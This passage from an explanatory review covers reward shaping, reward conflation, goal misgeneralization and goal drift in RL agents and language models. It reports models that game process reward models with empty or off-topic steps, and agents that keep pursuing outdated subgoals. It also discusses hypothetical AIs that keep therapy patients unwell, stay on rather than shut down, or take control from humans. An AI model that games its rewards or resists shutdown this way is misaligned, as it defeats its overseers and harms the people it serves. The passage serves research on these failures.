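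*From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024) shows that a language model is always the optimal "soft" Q-function for some reward, when each action adds one token (a word or piece of a word). The soft Bellman equation uses a smooth combination of all the values instead of only the highest, so worse options keep some probability. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander et al., 2025) establishes a one-to-one correspondence between models that generate text one token at a time and models that score whole sequences, and shows that this correspondence is a special case of the soft Bellman equation. Any set of next-token probabilities can therefore be interpreted as consistent values for some goal, so this kind of consistency is not evidence that a model has a goal.

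A more informative test has to treat different texts as the same situation, for example two wordings of an offer to sell a key for five coins. A model that accepts one and refuses the other then appears inconsistent. But the result depends on which differences the tester decides don't matter.

If the final values are fixed in advance, an agent can also fail the test in a tree. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a runner in a mountain race who chooses between a ridge path and a forest path, both of which fork later. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to certain success at the finish, and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to a slower finish with a 3/4 chance of success.

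The runner's policy comes from taking a model that assumes random choices at each fork and conditioning it on success, so the runner chooses each path in proportion to how often it leads to success under the model. With random choices at the next fork, the ridge succeeds half the time and the forest three quarters of the time, so the runner picks the ridge with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4. But the runner follows the same policy at the next fork and always avoids the chasm there. The ridge is therefore worth 1 to this runner, who valued it at 1/2 by assuming a random choice at the next fork.

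Karwowski and Douglas call this incoherence and measure it by how far a policy's choices differ from those its own future results would support. They prove that retraining a model on its own actions reduces incoherence and improves its results. But coherence, as they define it, doesn't require optimal behaviour. A runner who correctly values the ridge at 1 and the forest at 3/4, but chooses in proportion to these values, takes the ridge with probability 4/7. This runner succeeds about 89% of the time, compared with 85% before, but would succeed every time by always taking the ridge.

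### The objection that any behaviour maximizes something

A common objection to arguments about consistency is that every agent maximizes some utility function. If utility can depend on the whole history of what happens, we can give the agent a point each time it does what it was going to do anyway. An agent that twitches at random, or a rock that does nothing, then gets the highest possible score. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* runs into the same difficulty in defining coherence for simple agents, since every policy is optimal for some reward that depends on states and actions.

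In the robot's faulty table, for example, the entry for having the key is 3, although the best next situation is worth 10, so the gap is −7. If the robot also receives a reward of −7 for any move it makes from there, the entry is correct, because −7 + 10 = 3. The start has a gap of +6, which is likewise removed by a reward equal to the gap, in this case 6 for any first move. With both rewards, the table has no gaps, and skipping the key is the best thing the robot can do. It scores 6 + 4 = 10 with the tin, compared with 6 − 7 + 10 = 9 with the parcel.

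Wentworth and Lorell accept the mathematics but reply that the objection misses the point of consistency. They want to know whether a system maximizes utility over some particular thing, such as the state of the world long after it acts. In that case, the rewards on the way are zero by definition, so they can't account for the gaps. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Any field is possible with the right arrangement of charges, but in a region without charges, the field has to obey strict equations whatever charges lie outside it. Similarly, the consistency condition restricts an agent's values during periods when nothing it directly cares about is happening. If an agent's choices violate the condition during those periods, any utility function that fits the choices must be mostly about the short term.

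Grace (2021) offers a different reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent can be incoherent by the preferences it actually has, even if an outsider can invent other preferences that fit its behaviour. For example, a robot whose goal is a high score has failed if it gets a tin instead, even if the same three moves would have achieved another robot's goal.

These replies work well against the rock but less well against agents that care about both the future and the present. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes objects that it seems to leave only two options, coherent pursuit of a long-term goal and uninteresting behaviour like a rock's. His counterexample is Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and also wants to act with honour and integrity at all times. If Bob turns down a chance to clear his debt by cheating a customer, a check that counts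 only his final bank balance will show a gap even though he has made no mistake, because it leaves out his wish to act with integrity.

Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, gives the example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another. This is self-defeating if the customer cares which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. Byrnes also proposes that an AI could judge plans both by their final results and by whether humans remain in control throughout. The second preference has to cover the whole period, because an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could take control away now and return it much later. Byrnes agrees that there are good reasons to expect powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, but argues that they could have other preferences as well.

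Bob's honour limits what the consistency condition can reveal about him, but the condition still applies. If he has two equally honest ways to earn money, he should choose the one that clears more of his debt. Wentworth and Lorell similarly accept in the comments that an agent may care about events at several points in time, provided that long stretches without reward separate them.

We still need a way to distinguish Bob's honour from the robot's rewards of 6 and −7, since both remove a gap. The only basis for the robot's rewards is that they make its table consistent, and they can't be used to predict what it would do in another building. Bob's honour is a simple rule from which we can predict that he will also refuse to cheat in situations nobody has observed. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* considers including this difference in the definition by calling a policy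 coherent only if it is optimal for a simple reward function. Researchers would then have to agree on what counts as simple, and the same policy can be optimal for many different rewards.

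## Subgoals rewarded as if they were ends

The robot with swapped scores had consistent values, but it brought a tin to someone who wanted a parcel. Such accidental swaps are rare. Agents much more often get consistent values for the wrong goal when they are rewarded for a useful step, such as getting a key, as though people wanted that step for its own sake.

An agent that scores only when it picks up a parcel may wander for a long time before it scores, and even after three successful trips the learning robot valued the key at only half its worth. A point for getting the key would teach the robot faster. But suppose it instead earns a point for every move on which it is holding the key, has unlimited moves, and finishes the task when it picks up the parcel. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point per move forever is worth 100. Picking up the parcel brings only 10 and ends the stream of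 points, so the robot stands outside the room with the key and never goes in.

This robot's value table can satisfy the consistency condition everywhere because it fits the reward the robot receives. That reward is a proxy reward, which drives the training but may differ from the reward that expresses the intended goal.

### A blend of reward and value

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) calls this mistake conflation. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, if the assistant thinks she likes the taste, it will cook vegetables more often when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

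To define conflation exactly, let *r* be the true reward of each state, *V* its value and *r̂* the proxy reward. The proxy conflates reward and value if

*c* · *r̂* + *k* = (1 − β) · *r* + β · *V*

for some positive number *c*, some number *k*, and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers *c* and *k* only change the unit and the zero point, which don't affect how the proxy ranks policies. The weight β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1 the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value, and at β = 1 it is all value.

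The tasks in the paper never end, so Marklund and colleagues rate a policy by its average reward per step in the long run. The value of a state is then the total amount by which an agent can expect to beat this average if it starts there and follows the best policy.

Their main example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a subgoal with a reward of −1, and a final goal with a large reward *M*. In each state the agent can choose to move or stay. If it tries to move out of the common state, it succeeds only with a small probability ε and otherwise stays there. Moving from the subgoal always leads to the final goal. From the final goal the agent always returns to the common state, but it can stay in either of the other two states indefinitely.

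With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/100, the best policy is to keep moving. A round trip takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one at the subgoal and one at the final goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to go to the subgoal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the trainer puts a reward of 1 on the subgoal to encourage the agent to reach it. A round trip earns 21 in proxy reward over the same 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. Staying at the subgoal earns 1 per step, almost five times as much. An agent that maximizes the proxy will therefore stay at the subgoal, and its average true reward will be −1, the lowest possible.

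The proxy still gives the final goal twenty times the reward of the subgoal, but each visit to the final goal commits the agent to a wait of about 100 steps that earn nothing. If the subgoal's reward is *x*, staying at the subgoal earns more when *x* is greater than (*x* + 20)/102. This holds for any *x* above 0.198, which is about one hundredth of the final goal's reward.

A small β is enough to produce rewards of this size because the subgoal's value is high. An agent at the subgoal has skipped an average wait of 100 steps, which is worth 18.6 at the best policy's average of 0.186 per step.

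| State | True reward | Value, compared with the common state | Proxy reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoal | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Final goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

At β = 0.1, the subgoal's proxy reward is about 1, the value the trainer chose above. The agent starts to prefer staying when β exceeds about 0.061.

### Why learned rewards tend toward value

Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems about conflation. The main one is that in the three-state example, any degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst possible result if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. How large and how small depends on the degree of conflation, β. With ε = 1/100, a β of 0.05 does no harm when *M* = 20, but any β above about 0.011 does when *M* = 1,000. The proof's conditions are stricter than necessary. For β = 0.1, it assumes that *M* is above 900, although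 20 is enough when ε is 1/100.

Trainers could avoid rewarding subgoals if they wrote the reward by hand, but writing a good one is hard, so they often have an algorithm learn it from people's choices. In the usual method, a person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour. The algorithm then finds the rewards that best explain the choices, under the assumption that the person tends to choose the clip with the higher total reward.

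People also care about what a clip leads to, just as someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age. Marklund and colleagues therefore model the person as scoring each clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. A logistic function turns the difference between the two scores into the probability of choosing one clip over the other, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

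Their theorem on reward learning covers pairs of single-move clips that start from the same state. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels out. The person's choice then depends only on the difference in value between the two end states, but the algorithm attributes it to a difference in reward. The algorithm can match the person's choices only by setting the difference in reward equal to the difference in value. If the comparisons link all the states and there is unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1.

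In the three-state example, a person might compare a clip in which the agent reaches the subgoal with one in which it stays in the common state. The subgoal's value is 18.6 higher, so the person correctly picks the first clip almost every time. From such choices, the algorithm assigns the subgoal a reward 18.6 higher than the common state's, although the subgoal's true reward is 1 lower.

The last theorem combines the two results. If the algorithm learns the reward for the three-state example in this way, an agent that maximizes it gets a true average of −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as *M* exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 1/100 this minimum is about 1.01, so the final goal's reward doesn't have to be large.

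The theorem on reward learning assumes, among other idealizations, that people know the true value of every state. The most important idealization may be the length of the clips. In a long clip, the score depends more on the rewards along the way and less on the value of the end state. Marklund and colleagues expect the learned reward to then be a mixture of reward and value, and severe misalignment to follow, but they don't prove it. The main theorem makes this plausible for some environments, where even a small share of value in the mixture is enough to cause severe misalignment.

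### Where conflation does the most damage

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation: the agent cannot often revisit high-reward states, and it can often visit some states that have high value but a reward well below average.

Changing the example shows why both matter. If a move out of the common state always succeeds (ε = 1), a round trip takes three steps. With a reward of 1 on the subgoal, it earns 21/3 = 7 per step, so the agent keeps moving. It would stay at the subgoal only if the reward there exceeded 10. If the agent could not stay at the subgoal, a reward there would only make the round trip more attractive. If the subgoal's true reward were 0.15 instead of −1, an agent that stayed there would lose very little.

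The best example from an actual experiment comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Marklund and colleagues take it from a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. To finish the level, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder because good things normally follow. Finishing the level ends the game and any further reward, but the agent can reach the top of the ladder any number of times. The trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

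The evidence from Private Eye, a second game in the same study, is less clear. The agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped toward the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues suspect that the learned reward also gave credit for near misses, which they regard as a separate problem.

They also describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If its reward is based on which transcripts human therapists prefer, it may earn something for each short success, but nothing more from a patient who is cured and leaves. The AI might then keep its patients at the one-minute stage. In the second, people want an AI to shut itself down, and it earns some reward for each step toward shutdown. It could then earn more by staying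 on and repeating those steps than by shutting down.

No experiment has tested either case, and nobody has measured β for the ladder agent. Marklund and colleagues accept that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. Their main theorem covers a single example, and they leave a general version to future work. They prove that a little conflation can be disastrous, but they don't establish how often it is.

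### Paying for progress instead

A trainer can reward subgoals without changing the best policy, as long as the agent has to give the reward back when it loses the progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how. The trainer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state. On each move the agent then receives, on top of the true reward,

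γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is the rise in potential. The rises and falls cancel over any loop that returns the agent to its starting state. Suppose the trainer of the three-state agent gives the subgoal a potential of 2 and the other states a potential of 0. The agent gets 2 when it reaches the subgoal, nothing extra while it stays, and −2 when it leaves. A round trip still earns 19 in 102 steps, and staying at the subgoal still earns −1 per step. The conflated reward of 1 also added 2 to the subgoal's true reward of −1, but it did so on every step the agent spent there.

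With discounting, loops no longer cancel exactly, but the best policy is still the same. If the agent passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the extra payments is

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does γ²Φ(*s*₂), and so on. After *n* moves, only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) is left. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as *n* grows, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀). All policies start from *s*₀, so the added rewards change every policy's total by the same amount without changing their ranking. The argument applies to every possible sequence of states, so it also applies on average when moves have random results.

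For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and a subgoal has a potential of 10. An agent that arrives from a state with a potential of 0 receives a reward of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Each further step it stays at the subgoal gives a reward of 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. If it stays forever, the discounted sum of these penalties is −9.9, which exactly cancels the reward for arriving.

In a task that ends, the potential has to be zero at the end, or the agent keeps some of the extra reward. Suppose the robot finds the door to the locked room open and has two moves left. It should go in and pick up the parcel, which is worth 10. If it gets a single bonus of 7 for picking up the key, it does better by taking the key and then the tin, for 7 + 4 = 11. If the key instead raises the potential to 7, the robot loses that 7 when the potential returns to zero at the end, so the key and the tin together bring only 4. *When LLM Reward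 Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards that language models write for other learning agents, also notes that a bonus the agent can collect only once removes the incentive to repeat a step but can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

The value function is a particularly useful potential. With the correct value table as its potential, the robot gets a shaping reward of 10 − 10 = 0 on its first move if it fetches the key and 4 − 10 = −6 if it doesn't. The difference of 6 is the key's instrumental value, and it shows up in the reward immediately, so the robot doesn't have to look ahead. Conflation also uses the value function, but it rewards the agent for being in a high-value state, whereas shaping rewards it for the change in value.

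This also explains a result that Marklund and colleagues report from W. Bradley Knox and colleagues. If a learned reward equals the advantage of each action (the value of taking it minus the value of the state), the best policies don't change, because the advantage is the true reward plus a shaping payment with the value function as the potential. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did badly in a set of tasks when they were trained on a learned reward that only approximated the advantage. Errors in an approximate advantage need not cancel the way differences in a potential do.

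Errors in the potential Φ are less serious. The proof holds whether or not Φ is accurate, so a bad potential can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but adds the potential to its initial value estimates. The potential therefore works like a first guess at the value table, which the agent corrects with experience.

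Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the trainer knows more about the environment, any other addition to the true reward, except one that only rescales it, may make a worse policy optimal. Some of these additions are harmless in particular environments, as the reward of 1 on the subgoal is when every move succeeds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to the reward that leave a given task's best policies unchanged.

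### The bicycle and the boat

Ng and colleagues developed their method partly to explain some well-known failures, which they traced to rewards that didn't come from a potential. In one of these, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and learned to ride around it at varying distances without ever arriving.

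An agent can gain reward by circling whenever the reward for approaching its goal is larger than the penalty for moving away. Suppose it earns a point for every metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing when it retreats. If it loops from 20 metres away to 15 and back again, it earns 5 points per lap. If the reward were instead the change in a potential equal to minus the distance, with no discounting, the agent would gain 5 points on the way in and lose 5 on the way out. Ng and colleagues show how to construct such potentials from distances and from subgoals.

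Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a later example in 2016, from a boat racing game. The agent was supposed to complete laps as fast as possible, but it earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same few targets repeatedly without completing the lap.

A potential equal to the number of different targets hit on the current lap would have rewarded each target only once. The state would have to record which targets the boat had already hit, since otherwise a second hit would look the same as a first. The potential would also return to zero at the finish line, so completing a lap would need its own reward, which the target rewards could guide the boat toward but not replace.

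### Step rewards for reasoning models

A language model that solves a mathematics problem in writing is in a similar position to the robot. Its answer can be judged only at the end, and if the solution is long, that result gives little indication of which steps helped. Developers have therefore trained separate models, called process reward models, to score each step. A correct step is a means to a correct answer, so using these scores as rewards means rewarding subgoals.

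Several groups have found that models learn to collect the step rewards without solving the problems. The four main experiments trained models on mathematics, using models that are small by current standards (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). These experiments are therefore better evidence of how step rewards fail than of how often they fail in the largest systems.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small open Qwen model that initially solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH test set. Training it with a reward for correct answers raised this to 30.6%. When they added the process reward model's step scores to that reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, then fell further. The model had learned to write many short, empty steps. One solution, which was supposed to find the tenth term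 of a sequence, began sensibly but ended with steps such as "ready" and "nothing". The process reward model scored these steps only between 0.1 and 0.2, but because the scores were positive, every additional step increased the total.

One of their remedies resembles potential-based shaping. Each step's reward is its own score minus the next step's score, and the last step receives only the reward for a correct answer. The scores in between cancel, so the step rewards add up to the first step's score, however many steps the model writes. Because the model chooses the first step, the full guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply, but that step's score is at most 1, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

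The other remedy subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lose points but never gain any. Accuracy was 30.7% with the differences alone and 31.4% with both remedies. The remedies prevented the damage, but with them the step scores raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone.

Step rewards can also favour one kind of step over another. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) analyses a solution in which the model plans for three steps and then calculates for six, making mistakes in the calculation. The planning steps get positive scores and the faulty steps get negative ones. If training sums the scores, the model plans more and calculates less, until it only plans. In the paper's experiments, training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, average accuracy on five benchmarks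 was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

They replaced the sum with the score of the worst step, so the model gains nothing by adding more good steps. Accuracy rose to 49.3%, but around the 270th update the model found another shortcut and began to write replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without seeing what comes after it, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed.

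In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they trained a model on step scores alone. With one process reward model, where they also used the worst step's score as the reward, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates while accuracy fell to 0%. The trained model answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake for a process reward model to detect.

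With another process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. Low accuracy was expected because the problems came from a difficult competition and the model was small, so the large rise in reward despite low accuracy is more informative. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which suggests that much of what the model had learned was style. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) reports the same divergence in models that generate text by gradually removing noise, where the step score rose during training as accuracy on the task fell.

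### What kept models working on the problem

Potential-based shaping would stop a model from earning reward for empty steps, but it would not have fixed training on step scores alone. If the only rewards are differences in potential, and the potential is zero at the end, every solution gets the same total, so training won't favor correct solutions without a separate reward for the correct answer.

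Cheng and colleagues supplied this by giving the training program the true answers to about 800 of their 8,000 problems. Training became stable, and accuracy reached 53.3%, compared with 48.3% when the program had true answers to all the problems but no step scores. Most of this lead comes from one benchmark, a school competition on which the combined method scored 82.5% and the other two methods 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods averaged between 45% and 46%. But the combined method also did best on average with two other starting models, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than the five-point gap suggests.

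Rewarding correct answers is not enough to make training safe. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in the combined method, training collapsed at the 365th update. The model had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and these ruined training in fewer than five updates.

Others have designed the reward so that the final answer takes priority over the steps. For one calculus problem, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a correct answer the full reward of 1 regardless of its step scores, and a known near miss 0.6. Any other answer earns partial credit for its steps, minus 0.3 if the model repeats steps in a loop, because models often repeat early steps that reliably earn credit. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), warns that each reward added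 to guide a model also gives it something new to exploit.

Two papers apply potentials to reasoning models. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the reasoning as the potential and states a theorem that the best policy is unchanged. The added rewards sum to the score of the finished response, which varies from one response to another, so cancellation alone can't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The guarantee also requires that a wrong answer can never score high enough to earn more total reward than a right one. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount that depends on the length of each part of the solution, so that the model loses reward for wasted words. The proof for discounted rewards requires the same discount throughout, so it doesn't automatically cover this version.

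In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without true answers, which are not available for every problem. Their process reward model writes a judgment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. When they based the reward on the verdict alone, the model being trained learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append a different problem that it could solve. The process reward model judged the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this.

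Rewarding the steps led the model to exploit the reward in two opposite ways. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps judged correct. A single mistake lowers that share less in a longer solution, by 1/39 instead of 1/19, and the model split simple additions into several steps until a problem that had taken it 19 steps took 39. In another version, the reward for each step was divided by the number of steps, and the model put its entire solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues countered both with penalties based on the number of steps.

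Their best process reward model, used only for its final verdict and with the format rules in place, raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% from training on the true answers. The step judgments still contributed, because the process reward model wrote them out before its verdict, and a version that gave only a verdict did worse. But the model in training was rewarded for solutions that the process reward model judged correct as a whole, rather than for individual steps. This is much closer to what its trainers wanted.

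## Subgoals that are still pursued after they stop being useful

An agent can keep pursuing a subgoal after it stops being useful. This can happen even if the agent's reward, unlike the conflated rewards that Marklund and colleagues describe, expresses exactly what its trainers want. To test for this, researchers give an agent a subgoal, make the subgoal useless, and see whether the agent still pursues it. For example, they could leave the parcel's room unlocked and see whether the robot still fetches the key.

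The lasting form of this failure is called intrinsification, which *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes as an AI system adopting an instrumental goal, such as making money or gaining power, as a permanent objective. It is much harder to demonstrate than an agent fetching a key it doesn't need.

### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of the test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest it opened used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting.

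The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting the extra ones delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

In the training mazes, an agent that collected keys and opened some chests along the way did about as well as one whose only goal was to open chests. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent still acts capably in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They contrast this with a capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

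Another of their experiments shows that an agent's value function may not match its behaviour. In the game CoinRun, the agent runs to the right to reach a coin, which during training was always next to the wall at the end of the level. One network chose the agent's moves and another estimated values. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimated value was highest just before the wall. Someone who looked only at the value function would have expected the agent to stop there, but it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

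In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built their own version of keys and chests to see how much corrective training an agent needs. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agents failed in mazes with surplus keys unless about 10% of the training mazes also had surplus keys.

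They also proved that training on a small share of mazes with surplus keys may not be enough to correct the agent's behavior. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training mazes have surplus keys, an agent that handles those mazes badly loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore never fix the problem.

Training worked better when the program favoured mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. When the exact best scores were available, the most flexible version of this method succeeded even when surplus keys were very rare. But when it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training, because agents seldom score well by chance when chests are scarce.

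*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar failure with shields. Agents gained a point for each apple they collected and lost a point when they collided with a monster. One agent trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples.

A language model can pursue a useless key without any training in mazes of this kind. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids represented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached its destination in every run. When the grid had a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The key had never been useful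 in these grids, so the model wasn't pursuing a subgoal that had stopped being useful. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### A fund manager with a temporary goal

Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of intrinsification in language models that work for longer periods. Each model managed a portfolio at a fictional fund, Apex Capital, and its final goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It first had to maximize profit and ignore emissions until the fund managed $5 billion, which would allow larger environmental investments. Then it had to ignore profit, put its whole budget into cutting emissions, and sell stocks with comparatively high emissions. Nobody would tell the model when to switch, so it had to keep checking the size of the fund.

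The researchers decided in advance when the fund would reach $5 billion, regardless of what the model did. The profit phase lasted 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps, each representing a quarter of a year, and the researchers scored the 10 steps after it. The longest profit phase produced about 91,000 tokens of text on average.

The researchers ran the second phase with 20 random seeds in each condition. But for each model, all 20 runs continued from the same record of the first phase, so they can't show how much the results depended on that record. The researchers had regenerated the record if the model ended the first phase with less than 95% of its portfolio in the profitable, high-emission stocks.

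Arike and colleagues used two scores, both from 0 to 1:

- **Drift through actions** compares the share of the available budget that the model put into low-emission stocks with the share in a baseline run, where it had pursued low emissions from the start. If the share was 80% in the baseline and 60% after a profit phase, the score is 0.2.
- **Drift through inaction** is the share of the final portfolio still in high-emission stocks, minus the same share in the baseline. It measures the failure to sell.

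One transcript from the second phase includes both. The model held about $348 million of its $627 million portfolio in high-emission stocks and sold none of them. It also decided to spend half its new budget on two oil companies, citing stakeholders' concerns. Those purchases failed only because neither stock was available that quarter.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through actions in 240 runs, half of which included emails and news articles favouring profit. Even after 64 steps, it drifted only slightly, through inaction, in the hardest conditions.

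Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through actions. The contrast was clearest for Claude 3.5 Haiku when it faced no outside pressure. It directed its new purchases almost perfectly but kept more of its old stocks as the profit phase got longer.

The researchers also asked each model at the end what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered correctly. Without outside pressure, only GPT-4o mini ever named profit alone, while the others, when they drifted, almost always described a mixture of the two goals.

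### Newer models with the goals reversed

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two with and without extended reasoning. They reversed the goals, so the models first had to cut emissions until the fund's total fell below a threshold, and then had to maximize profit. The first phase lasted 16 or 32 steps and the second lasted 10.

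The drift score depends on what the model holds at each step, so it can return to zero if the model corrects itself. For a fully invested portfolio, the score is the share held in the wrong stocks.

The newer models consistently identified when the goal had changed, and most drifted little afterwards. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the main exceptions. After 32 steps of cutting emissions, both identified maximizing profit as their new goal but pursued it imperfectly, and extended reasoning didn't prevent this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B correctly names profit as the only objective and calls two low-emission stocks "prime candidates for sale", but keeps them because it has received no explicit order to sell, although its instructions told it to reallocate old investments.

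Many models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. In this version, GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and the next 10 steps, then a newer model continued from its record for another 10. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning consistently returned to zero drift after a 16-step first phase, and only GPT-5.1 did after a 32-step one. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited.

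The effect was smaller in a simulated emergency room, where models first had to prioritize the sickest patients and later those with insurance. After a takeover there, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may have helped, since the model only had to sort a queue. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

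### Other explanations for continued pursuit

An agent that keeps pursuing a subgoal after it stops being useful may have come to value it for its own sake, but it may also be copying its earlier actions, following an ambiguous instruction in a way nobody intended, or failing to work out what to do. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) similarly notes that a single drift score can't show which failure occurred. It describes one failure in which the original intention is missing from the text the model is working with, and another in which the intention is still there but the model has lost track of which object it refers to.

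The difference between buying and selling is evidence against a changed goal. A model that had come to value low emissions for their own sake would keep buying low-emission stocks. Most of the newer models that drifted after a takeover bought the profitable stocks but didn't sell the old ones. GPT-4o mini is a better candidate for a changed goal, since it sometimes also described the temporary goal as its own.

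Even so, its drift was probably not permanent. These models' parameters don't change during a run, so anything they picked up in the profit phase was in the text they were continuing. When Arike and colleagues deleted that text but kept the portfolio and the instructions, drift no longer rose significantly with the length of the profit phase. The agent in the key mazes is closer to intrinsification because training had built its attraction to keys into the network, so it would carry that attraction into every new maze. But Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain their agents' behaviour.

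Copying earlier behavior fits the language-model results better. In the first fund experiment, models with a strongly worded goal hardly drifted when they faced only outside pressure. They could stay on course by repeating their earlier actions, but after a switch they had to stop repeating them. To test whether the length of the text caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower than in the original experiment.

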